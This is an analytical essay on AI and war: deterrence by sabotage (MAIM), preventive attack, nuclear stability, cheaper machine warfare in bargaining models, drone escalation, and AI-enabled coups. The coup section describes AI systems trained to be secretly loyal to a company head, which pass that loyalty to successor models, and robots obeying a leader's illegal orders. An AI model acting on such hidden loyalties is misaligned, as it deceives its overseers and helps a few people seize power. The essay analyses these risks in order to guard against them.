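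Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of attack can keep the peace. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, states would sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance. They might begin with covert operations to spoil the training of a new AI and, if necessary, escalate to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this threat to deter every government from making such a bid, and they believe that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and give rivals enough visibility into the work done there.

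The proposal fits the two-period model well. With a war cost of 0.2, A gets 2.3 if its project provokes a preventive war, and 2.5 if it gives up the project and the two sides split the province evenly. A therefore does better to give up the project, provided B can verify that it has.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases are also evidence that leaders hold back.

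In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat of a preventive attack is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for striking. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could also stop them from attacking, so the threat might encourage it to hurry. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and might easily misread what it saw.

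Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the doctrine it is modeled on. The nuclear superpowers could wait, because each could still retaliate after a first strike, but under MAIM each state must be ready to strike before it is too late.

His objections apply more strongly to missile strikes than to covert sabotage, which B could attempt at much lower risk. Mueller points out that a state that expects to remain undetected is hard to deter with threats of retaliation, but that attacks small enough to conceal may not achieve much. B might delay A's project by a few months without knowing whether the sabotage had worked.

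Sabotage may also become routine. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the race between America and China as a game. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want a threat of sabotage that nobody has to carry out. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", pre-emptive strikes and repeated play. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable, even repeated play, which makes cooperation easier in many games. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's models when they include dangers to both countries, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

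### How likely is an attack?

The most direct study of the question is by two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash. Their paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* develops a framework of variables that raise or lower the pressure for preventive military action. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios. It estimates that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

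The two-period model suggests an explanation for the second finding, even though a state about to fall behind has more to fear than one already ahead. The leader is likely to win, so it has less to lose by fighting. Suppose A already has its AIs and a 95% chance of winning, but B is about to catch up and restore even odds. A is now the declining state. If war costs 2, fighting now is worth 0.95 × 5 − 2 = 2.75 to A. Waiting is worth at most 1, because a later war would be worth 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0 to A. A therefore attacks, although the same cost deterred B in the earlier example.

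In practice, A might not need a war. It could threaten B or sabotage B's project, and B might accept peace on A's terms by giving up the project, if A could check that B had done so.

Leaders are also more likely to attack if they believe AI will be powerful. The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND work that advisers who persuade a government that AGI will transform the world may help it prepare, but may also give it a reason to strike. Keeping governments ignorant would not be safe either, because a leader who learned the truth late and suddenly would have less time to find a peaceful response.

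Some policy writers already discuss preventive measures openly. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes considers what would happen if a surprise breakthrough put China close to AGI before the United States. He urges the American government to study whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes could prevent that. Studying these options is far from using them, but Chinese officials can read the report too and may reasonably worry about the safety of their data centres.

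### Would AGI undo nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon, whose bargaining model underlies this discussion, doubts that AGI could shift power so drastically between states with nuclear weapons. He argues in the 2025 RAND collection that AGI would have to let its owner either destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Fearon does not see how even a very intelligent AI could reliably estimate the chance of success without any real tests to learn from. The defender could also add decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its control systems off from outside networks. If AI made missile submarines easy to find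 in the oceans, the nuclear powers could keep them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Even a perfect missile shield would not rule out a nuclear attack, because a determined state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities or send them into port on undersea drones.

North Korea has about 2% of China's population and 7% of America's. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless it had a strong ally. Fearon argues that its small arsenal now makes it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflicts without nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger and more skilful side wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. If AGI made A's economy ten times larger, that would help A in a conflict without nuclear weapons, but it might not help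 much in a nuclear conflict over B's survival.

In the model, nuclear weapons give B two reasons to wait. They raise the cost of a preventive war, from 0.2 to 2 in the earlier example. They also protect B after A grows stronger, because A still cannot safely take what B cares about most.

Fearon qualifies his claim. He thinks an early lead in AGI could help a state seize territory that is not vital to a nuclear rival, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If AGI weakened existing nuclear forces, states would build new ones, which would be costly and sometimes dangerous. Even then, he considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

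His argument is persuasive about conquest, as long as defenders have time to adapt. New submarines and separate control systems take years to build, but an AI-driven shift in power might take months. His argument also gives no reason to think that countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would be safe. If A and B are two such countries, the figures with the lower cost of war may describe them better.

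### When belief is enough

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders may not believe him. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers believe about AGI than on how close it is. In the two-period model with a war cost of 0.2, suppose A's chance of winning will rise only to 0.6, but B's cabinet believes it will reach 0.95. B attacks and gets an expected payoff of 2.3, but it could have had up to 2.4 by waiting. Because of the false forecast, the two countries lose a total of 0.4.

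Mueller does not think this makes war likely. Fear of falling behind gives leaders a motive to attack, but they must also decide that an attack would work and be worth the consequences, and they are usually averse to knowingly taking large risks. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state desperate enough to start a disastrous war. China might instead let the Americans reach AGI first, copy their work, and try to put it to better use, in which case attacking American laboratories would be self-defeating. Mazarr likewise reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see no approaching moment of profound disadvantage and regard the competition as gradual. These are current beliefs, and one dramatic demonstration could change them.

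Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating the military power of AGI. He admits that governments have little control over this, since companies have a strong incentive to make large claims to attract investors.

### Fast or slow

Two other contributors to the collection disagree about whether rapid progress makes a preventive war more or less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. Governments can count missiles by satellite, but AI progress depends largely on data, private code and closed computing clusters, so each government must guess how far the other has got. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a faster race, in which rivals could watch each other's progress,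 would shorten the dangerous period. AGI might then help leaders predict how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies in a race cut corners, and the leading ones state in their policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after years of strategic thinking, diplomacy and contact between rival militaries, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Brundage warns that a government could come under overwhelming pressure to strike first, even on incomplete information, if it believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

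In 2025 Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast.

The two partly address different causes of war. Greater openness would help if B might attack because it overestimated A's lead, but not if B's fears were accurate. Powell illustrates this with Britain in the 1930s. Uncertainty about Hitler's aims at first encouraged the British to make concessions, and they became more willing to fight as they learned more. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

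Speed also makes the commitment problem worse, because a weaker state can adjust to a gradual decline more easily than to a sudden one. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest if the eventual shift in power is small and governments are likely to exaggerate it. If the shift is large and the race is fast and fully visible, B could clearly see its defeat coming and have little time to negotiate.

Speed would be less dangerous if leads were small. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. Brundage's point that AI companies are poorly protected against theft by foreign governments supports this. Stealing a model would reduce A's lead and B's reason to attack, though the thieves might use the model recklessly.

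Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that no state would gain control over the rest at any single moment. But many small steps within a few months could shift power as much as one large step. Whether the change counts as gradual therefore depends on how quickly a rival can respond.

### Making a rival's lead survivable

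Two RAND proposals from 2026 aim to reduce what a state would lose by falling behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however development unfolds, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. They recommend making the American AI industry harder to cripple and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises between states not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence about rivals, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind.

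In the model, if B learns to withstand A's new weapons, A's later chance of winning falls. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.6 would remove B's reason to attack without requiring B to trust A. If A instead protects its own data centres, a small raid becomes less likely to succeed, which may discourage B, but B could also attack before the protection is complete or plan a larger attack. The safest investments are therefore those that help the weaker side survive, and A may benefit from letting B make them.

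## Cheaper wars and leaders who do not pay for them

A government that does not fear becoming weaker may still go to war if it expects to lose little by fighting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, argues that soldiers' deaths are a political barrier to war. It adds that, according to some studies, countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can send autonomous systems instead of troops. Machines could have this effect by making war less of a burden on the whole country, or mainly on the leader who orders it.

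### When small errors are enough

A and B still dispute a province worth 100. A's cabinet puts its chance of winning a war at 70%, while B's cabinet puts A's chance at 50%. If war would cost each side 10, A will accept no less than 60 and B will give up no more than 60, so they can settle at exactly 60. Then both countries replace many of their soldiers with machines, and the cost of war falls to 5 each. A now demands at least 65 and B offers at most 55, so they can no longer agree, even though neither cabinet has become greedier or worse informed.

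Cheaper war narrows the bargaining range, so the two forecasts have to agree more closely.

| Cost of war to each side | Least A accepts | Most B offers | Largest disagreement that allows a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 20 points |
| 5 | 65 | 55 | 10 points |
| 1 | 69 | 51 | 2 points |

Low costs do not cause war by themselves. If both cabinets put A's chance of winning at 60% and war cost each side only 1, both would still prefer any division that gave A between 59 and 61 to fighting. But this requires them to forecast the war almost identically, which governments rarely do.

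Lower costs of war also encourage hard bargaining. In the earlier case, A has a 60% chance of winning but doesn't know whether war would cost B 10 or 35. A can demand 70, which B will accept in either case, or 95, which B will accept only if war would cost it 35. Refusal means war. If war costs A 10, the larger demand is worth making when the chance of refusal is below about 56%. If machines reduce A's cost to nothing, that threshold rises to about 71%, so A will accept a higher risk of war.

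If the costs of war fall for A alone and B knows it, B may concede more rather than fight. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that drones can be good tools of coercion because they show an adversary that the attacker can afford to keep striking for a long time. *The drone revolution?* extends the argument to rebel groups and counts the Houthis in Yemen as an early success against a foreign state that had intervened there. A threat that is cheap to carry out may therefore replace a war, on terms that favour the side able to make it.

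More frequent wars could also do less harm in total, if each one were mild enough. A war in which each side loses 10 destroys 20 in total, and one in which each side loses 5 destroys 10. If halving the losses raised the chance of war from 10% to 15%, average destruction would fall from 2 to 1.5. If it raised the chance to 30%, average destruction would rise to 3. But this comparison has to include everyone the war hurts, and machines that spare A's soldiers may do nothing to protect B's civilians.

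### A leader's share of the losses

The examples above assume that cabinets take into account every loss their own countries would suffer. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) drops that assumption. It defines a leader's bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of the losses. A president who would receive 6% of the gains and bear 3% of the losses has a bias of 2, and one whose shares are equal has a bias of 1 and counts as unbiased. The gains can include glory, re-election or contracts for friends. Bias can also be below 1, for example if a democratic leader would lose office after a defeat.

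In their model, both countries know the odds, and either can pay the other to keep the peace. War costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. Let A's chance of winning be p, let the two countries' wealth be wA and wB, and let A's leader have a bias of β. Without a payment, A's leader wants war if

β × p × G × wB > [C + (1 − p) × G] × wA.

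The left side is what A expects to gain, multiplied by the leader's bias. The right side is what A expects to lose.

In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, both countries have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each country 10 (C = 0.1), and the winner takes 40 from the loser (G = 0.4). A's expected gain is 20 and its expected loss is 30 (10 from the cost of war and 20 from the chance of defeat), so war leaves A 10 worse off on average. A's leader still wants war if the bias β is above 1.5, because 20β is then greater than 30.

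B can try to buy peace. War would leave B 10 worse off too, so an unbiased leader of B will pay up to 10 to avoid it. The model assumes that A's leader takes the same share of a payment as of the spoils of war, so a leader with bias β will accept no less than 20 − 30/β. That minimum is 5 when the bias is 2, so B pays, but it rises above 10 when the bias is above 3, and B would then rather fight.

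AI forces could push a leader past that point. Suppose A's president would receive 6% of the gains from a war and, with a human army, bear 5% of the losses, because bereaved families can vote against the president. A's government then replaces most of the army with machines. The country would still lose 10 in a war, because taxpayers would have to replace the machines and trade would still suffer. But far fewer families would lose someone, so the president's share of the losses would fall.

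| President's share of losses | Bias | Payment the president requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | None | Peace |
| 3% | 2 | 5 | B pays, and there is peace |
| 1.5% | 4 | 12.5 | War |

In the last row, the countries fight even though nobody has misjudged the odds, B has offered to pay, and both countries expect the war to leave them worse off.

This example keeps the country's total cost at 10 to isolate the effect of the president's share. If machines also reduced the country's cost of war, a much smaller bias could lead to war. At a cost of 5 to each country, the president would want war with a bias above 1.25, and above about 1.67, B would not be willing to pay enough to prevent it. At a cost of 1, those thresholds would fall to 1.05 and about 1.11. In this model, two unbiased leaders who can trust each other's promises never fight, however low the cost of war. Jackson and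 Morelli suggest that this may help explain why democracies so rarely fight one another.

Payments are less reliable at preventing war if A could take the money and attack anyway. Jackson and Morelli describe a case in which paying 8 keeps the peace but paying 10 leads to war, because the larger sum raises the aggressor's chance of winning from about a half to three-quarters.

AI forces would probably change the behaviour of democratic leaders more than that of dictators, who may already ignore soldiers' deaths. Fear of how voters will react to those deaths is one of the restraints that make democracies less warlike, and AI forces could weaken it.

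### An AI for the president or for the country

Suppose the president with a bias of 4 asks an AI whether to accept a payment of 10 from B. An AI loyal to the president weighs the gains and losses as the president does, so it recommends refusing. An AI loyal to the country weighs an expected gain of 20 against an expected loss of 30, so it recommends peace even without a payment.

However, a legislature, a ministry or some other institution will have to give the country's AI its instructions. Such an institution is a good restraint only if its members suffer when the country goes to war. Legislators may not, and *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) found evidence of this in the United States Congress. The study compared legislators who had draft-age sons with those who had daughters of the same age. It collected 248 votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974, and its main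 analysis used the 140 clearest, covering 2,287 legislators.

Having a son who might be drafted made a legislator 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, when average support was 58%. The average legislator was 12.7 points more likely to vote for conscription a year after the son passed the draft's age limit than a year before it. This points to self-interest, because a parent who had merely learned more about the horrors of war would have no reason to vote differently once the son was too old to be drafted.

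McGuirk and colleagues present this as the first support for Jackson and Morelli's theory from something close to a natural experiment. It is good evidence that what legislators personally stand to lose affects war policy, but weaker evidence about starting wars, because the votes were about how to raise an army. Legislators with sons exposed to the draft were no less likely to vote with well-known hawks on measures unrelated to it.

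Even an institution that represents the whole country may choose to look aggressive. In Jackson and Morelli's example, a leader with a bias of 3 can extract 10 from an unbiased rival without a war. Peaceful citizens may therefore want a hawk to bargain for them, and a legislature might give its negotiating AI a hawkish mandate for the same reason. If both countries do this, neither will pay and they will fight. Even one hawk is risky when it is uncertain how much the winner of a war would take. If the winner turns out to take 60% of the loser's wealth instead of 40%, a bias of 3 leads to war where a bias of 2 would have secured a payment.

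*Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. In this version, war sometimes starts only after a long delay, and a country that can choose its leader always chooses one biased towards war. An AI that answers to the people who would suffer in a war therefore isn't enough to prevent one if those people are willing to gamble on the other side giving way.

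### Do voters care whether soldiers are at risk?

The example of the president assumes that voters punish leaders for casualties. Researchers can test this by asking people about wars that they or their relatives might have to fight. The National Interest's *News Flash* (2011) quotes Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky, whose survey experiment found that conscription reduces public support for war. *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War* found a more limited effect when Americans considered defending South Korea. The prospect of a draft reduced support among Democrats, though less so if it would spread the sacrifice more equally, and made no difference among Republicans.

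Opinion does not necessarily become policy. In *Drafting restraint*, Margulies notes little evidence that countries with conscription start fewer conflicts, and criticises earlier statistical tests for assuming that any form of conscription adds enough to the burden of war to restrain a government.

Warren's model in *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War* suggests another reason for the weak results. In the model, a fully conscripted army leads to more wars than a volunteer one if the government needs only weak support to start a war, but to fewer if it needs strong support. A leader who can ignore most of the public can make them fight anyway, whereas a leader who needs their approval has to persuade people who might be drafted. An army of machines would remove the need to recruit soldiers under both kinds of government.

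Experiments with drones test more directly how sparing soldiers affects support for force. Earlier studies found that Americans were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that these studies overestimated the effect. People who read that a government has chosen drones may guess that the mission is especially dangerous for troops, so they may be comparing two different missions. In three experiments, McDonald and Walsh led people to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support then did not differ between drones and ground troops.

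This is a serious problem for the simple claim that voters will support wars fought by machines. It does not refute Jackson and Morelli, because a leader who used machines might still expect fewer protests if the war went badly. People who support an operation beforehand may change their minds once soldiers die, and a short survey about a planned attack cannot measure that.

Voters also care about civilian deaths. Herzog (2026), in *Too Brutal for War*, asked Americans about military strikes that varied in expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and type of weapon. Expected civilian casualties influenced support most. Respondents also relied heavily on their general views of particular weapons, even when they had information about the strike's effects. A government with machine soldiers might therefore still face opposition at home if the machines killed many civilians.

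Evidence on fully autonomous weapons is more limited. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that ordinary surveys often find public opposition, while experiments in the United States suggest that support depends on the context. Those experiments may have inflated approval because they mostly used American participants and often terrorist targets, so their results may not apply to a war against another state over a province.

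### When nobody is on board

Soldiers' deaths can also make a war harder to stop. A government may feel less obliged to retaliate for a lost machine than for a lost pilot. On this argument, states with cheap, expendable machines could test each other, take losses and back down before anyone died.

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents differed in other ways, so *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) made a controlled comparison of responses to the loss of drones and crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 participants who had military experience. Teams of three to five had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country,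 Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory.

Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. Three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. All three crewed-plane teams recommended a military strike, and none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were all crewed-plane teams.

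The drone teams still wanted to respond to the loss, because they worried that doing nothing would make the United States look weak. They suggested measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and threats of sanctions. But as one of them agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator". Participants in these games joked about the drone having no crew. In the games with a crewed aircraft, one officer said that the gloves were off, and two teams were prepared to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

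The games were few, all the participants were American, and no live opponent responded to their plans. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. So a pilot's death is not the only thing that makes losing a crewed aircraft more dangerous.

A larger set of surveys shows both sides of the argument. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) asked people about an aircraft in a disputed territory, and varied whether it was a drone or had a crew. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* reports these results for 259 Americans:

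| Action | Support if it is a drone | Support if it has a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down the rival's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| Escalate after losing one's own aircraft | 23% | 64% |

Nearly 52% were willing to send a drone into the territory, about 10 points more than would send a crewed aircraft. Drones therefore seem to make incidents more common but less dangerous.

The net effect depends on how many more incidents drones cause. Suppose, very roughly, that these percentages were the chances of a government taking each step. Once a drone was in the territory, the chance of a shootdown followed by escalation would be 0.72 × 0.23, or about 17%. For a crewed aircraft, it would be 0.45 × 0.64, or about 29%. Each drone mission would be less likely to lead to escalation, but a state that flew drones more than about 1.7 times as often as it would have flown crewed aircraft would face more escalation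 overall. Drones are cheap enough that this could easily happen.

Not every public would respond like the Americans. CNAS also surveyed 656 people with an interest in defence, whose answers on escalation were close to the American public's, and 263 people in India. The Indian participants were much more willing than the Americans to escalate over a lost drone, and the difference in their willingness to escalate over drones and crewed aircraft was not statistically significant. CNAS suggests that long experience of fighting over Kashmir may explain this.

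### Drones in real crises

In May 2025, a month after gunmen massacred tourists in India, India and Pakistan used drones in an aerial battle with each other for the first time, according to CSIS's *What Led to the Recent Crisis Between India and Pakistan?*. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* describes drones as usually the least escalatory step, and notes that both sides used them to probe each other's defences. A ceasefire followed on 10 May. But Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* concludes that the widespread use of drones made it harder for both militaries to judge how far the conflict had escalated, and could make the next crisis less predictable. Both countries also used other weapons, so the case cannot show whether drones helped contain the fighting.

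The evidence from Europe is similarly mixed. In autumn 2025, Russia repeatedly flew drones into NATO territory. NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down, whereas they intercepted three Russian jets over Estonia without firing. No wider war followed, but Deep Cuts' *A Three Body Problem* warns of a growing risk of miscalculation, because it has become harder to tell deliberate signals from routine military friction and civilian drones.

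Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, is more optimistic than these accounts. He argues that drones limit escalation in two further ways, by collecting intelligence that may avert a serious conflict and by offending a target's honour less than other attacks do. He does not claim that they prevent war. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says that drones lead governments to use force in more situations, and he warns of moral hazard, meaning that leaders take more risks because they expect milder consequences. His findings are consistent with more small clashes and fewer large ones, but only as long as governments continue to treat drones as expendable.

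### From drones to AI armies

A highly capable AI system might not be expendable. One officer in Lin-Greenberg's wargames said that after losing an extremely sensitive aircraft, the United States could send in special forces or carry out a strike. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if repeated losses start to reduce a state's ability to fight. If A's army depended on a few data centres and B destroyed one without killing anyone, A might still respond as it would to a major attack.

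The wargames also concern attacks on machines rather than attacks in which machines kill people. If A's machines attacked a town in B, B's people would grieve for the dead as they would after an attack by human soldiers, and the fact that A had spared its own soldiers would give B no reason to restrain its response.

Today's drones can watch the disputed province or bomb it, but they cannot occupy it. AI forces that could patrol streets, guard bridges and run supply lines would make conquest itself cheaper. A's cabinet would then be deciding whether to seize the province, a far larger step than sending an aircraft over it. We can infer little about that decision from experiments about lost aircraft, but the bargaining model applies to it directly.

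CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds* reports that researchers expected drones to lower the barriers to using force mainly at home or in uncontested airspace. Drones at the time were easy to shoot down, which limited their use against a well-armed state. Better AI could weaken that limit and replace the people who still operate and command drones, some of whom might refuse an order. Lin-Greenberg regards the effect of greater autonomy as an open question.

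Wars could also last longer if losses are easy to replace. Lawfare reports that the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023, while the number of armed groups that had launched drone attacks rose from six to 91. It argues that drones are making civil wars in countries such as Sudan and Myanmar longer and bloodier. Each side in a war has to decide repeatedly whether to continue, and an army that can replace its losses from a factory has less reason to stop. If A and B both had such armies, their machines might fight for months without settling who gets the province, and the factories and the towns around them would become the obvious targets.

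## Factions and firms with loyal AIs

So far, each side in the dispute over the province has had one government giving the orders. But A's president, its generals and its largest AI company might each have AIs that obey nobody else. A could then face a civil war, whether or not it fights B.

### People who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their decisions, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, and sometimes enough of them do to thwart the dictator.

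This happened in Germany in March 1920. The government had ordered a volunteer naval brigade of about 5,000 men to disband, but the brigade marched on Berlin, where Wolfgang Kapp, the director of some agricultural banks, declared himself chancellor. Brecht (1966), in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, recalls that morning at the Chancellery, where he was an official. Most of the ministers had fled. He remembered how bare the decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp, so he put all the Chancellery's stamps in his overcoat. A man then came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked Brecht whether he would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he had sworn an oath to the constitution, and left with the stamps.

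Many others refused too. According to GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, Berlin's ministry officials stayed loyal to the legitimate government, the central bank would not pay the rebels, and a general strike cut off the city's electricity, gas and water. Kapp gave up on the fifth day.

Refusal had also helped the rebels. The night before, the defence minister, Gustav Noske, had asked his generals to fight the brigade, and all but one advised against it. General von Seeckt's reason was that "the German army does not shoot at the German army". If both sides had had obedient AIs, the AIs would have fought the brigade for Noske and done the clerical work for Kapp. The government might have survived without a strike, but only after fighting in the middle of Berlin.

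A government also can't count on its officials to refuse a usurper. Officials in the eastern provinces went along with Kapp. Brecht points out that Kapp was attacking the constitutional president, which made the right course clear. Officials faced a harder choice twelve years later, when the president himself appointed Papen and then Hitler.

AIs would probably weaken this check in stages. AI clerks could have drafted Kapp's decrees, but he would have needed robots to run the waterworks during the strike. A president who holds office legally and wants to stay on illegally would need fewer replacements, because many officials would be used to obeying.

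### Three routes to a coup

The word "coup" usually means an illegal attempt by soldiers or other elites to overthrow a government. Davidson and his co-authors also use it for a head of state removing the legal limits on his own power. They describe three ways AIs more capable than human experts could help someone carry out a coup.

The first is open loyalty to someone in office. In one of their scenarios, tension with a rival country leads an army to quickly replace its soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never specify which takes priority. If the head of state later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out. A's fear of war with B could therefore make a coup in A more likely.

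Forethought doesn't expect AIs to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law is, and a leader with good AI advisers could produce a persuasive legal argument for almost any order.

The second route is hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company replaces its researchers with obedient AIs and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation does the same to the next, and eventually some of these AIs design or control weapons for the army. They are intent-aligned, but their principal is the head of the company, not the army that bought them.

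In 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought it would be very difficult to hide such a loyalty in a prominent AI because the work would involve many people. Automating the research would remove those people, but detection methods should also improve. Detection will depend largely on whether auditors have AIs as good as the company's and can examine its training data and code.

The third route is exclusive access to the most capable AIs. A few people could use them to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a political campaign that nobody else could match. This route could work even if the army had no AIs. Access could narrow as rising costs force some companies to stop competing, and narrow further as the remaining companies replace their staff with AIs.

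Restricting a dangerous model can have the same effect. In 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, argues that such a model lets a group cause targeted disruption with fewer people. That is plausible, but disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it, as Kapp found when he held the government district but could not govern.

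### When a coup becomes a civil war

Davidson and his co-authors focus on whether somebody could seize power. They note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If those forces do intervene, a civil war may follow.

The political scientist Erica De Bruin finds that coup attempts are not especially likely to start civil wars, according to The Strategy Bridge's review of her book, *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. Yet De Bruin (2016), in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, estimates that about a quarter of civil wars begin when a coup fails and the security forces split. Both findings can be true because coups are common. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and many other attempts failed.

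Coup plotters often win by making success look inevitable. If they seize the television station and announce that the army is with them, a doubtful colonel may join them to avoid being on the losing side. Loyal AIs would not change sides for that reason. A battalion of robots loyal to A's parliament would keep fighting until the parliament's leaders told it to stop. Those leaders could still give in out of fear, but the plotters could no longer win by persuading individual officers to join them.

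Once neither side can win quickly, both have good reason to negotiate. Suppose A's president and a rebel general are fighting for control of the state, which is worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning and would lose 10 by continuing the war. Fighting on is therefore worth 40 to the general, while an even split would be worth 50.

Two countries with these odds could agree on the split and keep their armies, but a reunited country normally has only one army. The general would have to hand over the AI forces and could not then stop the president from taking everything back. If the general expects the president to keep the bargain with probability q, the settlement is worth 50q, so the general will accept it only if q is at least 80%. The threshold is higher if a betrayed general would be shot but one who lost the war could flee abroad. Counting execution as a loss of 50 raises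 it to 90%.

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) argues that this problem explains why civil wars rarely end in negotiated settlements. Between 1940 and 1990, negotiations ended 55% of wars between states but only 20% of civil wars. The enemies in civil wars often found terms they could accept. Of the 41 civil wars Walter studied, 17 included formal peace talks, and nearly all of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire. But the sides could not trust each other once they had disarmed. Disarming in small steps doesn't solve this, because at some step one side becomes unable to defend itself, and both can foresee that step.

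*Civil War Termination* (2013) adds that a government may go back on political concessions once it has recovered its strength or the rebels have disbanded. Rebels may therefore have to fight for everything, even when they would settle for less.

Sudan went to war in 2023 after a dispute over how to merge the regular army with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a separate paramilitary force. The RSF had grown from 7,000 troops in 2014 to perhaps 100,000. SWP's *Power Relations in Sudan after the Fall of Bashir* describes the two forces as almost equal in strength. According to FPRI's *Ambivalence about Sudan's Conflict* (2023), the army wanted to absorb the RSF within two years, while the RSF suggested ten. Weeks before the war began, the army's spokesman refused to sign a political agreement without a timetable. Dabanga's *Signing of Sudan’s Final Agreement postponed over SAF-RSF differences*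 quotes him as saying, "We cannot make an agreement when there are two armies in the country".

AI forces could make such a merger harder. Absorbing 100,000 soldiers takes years, which gives each side time to see how the other behaves. Control of AI forces might transfer with a single software update, which would leave the general defenseless within hours. The general could also surrender every robot but keep a hidden copy of the AI that designed them. The president would suspect this and might attack first.

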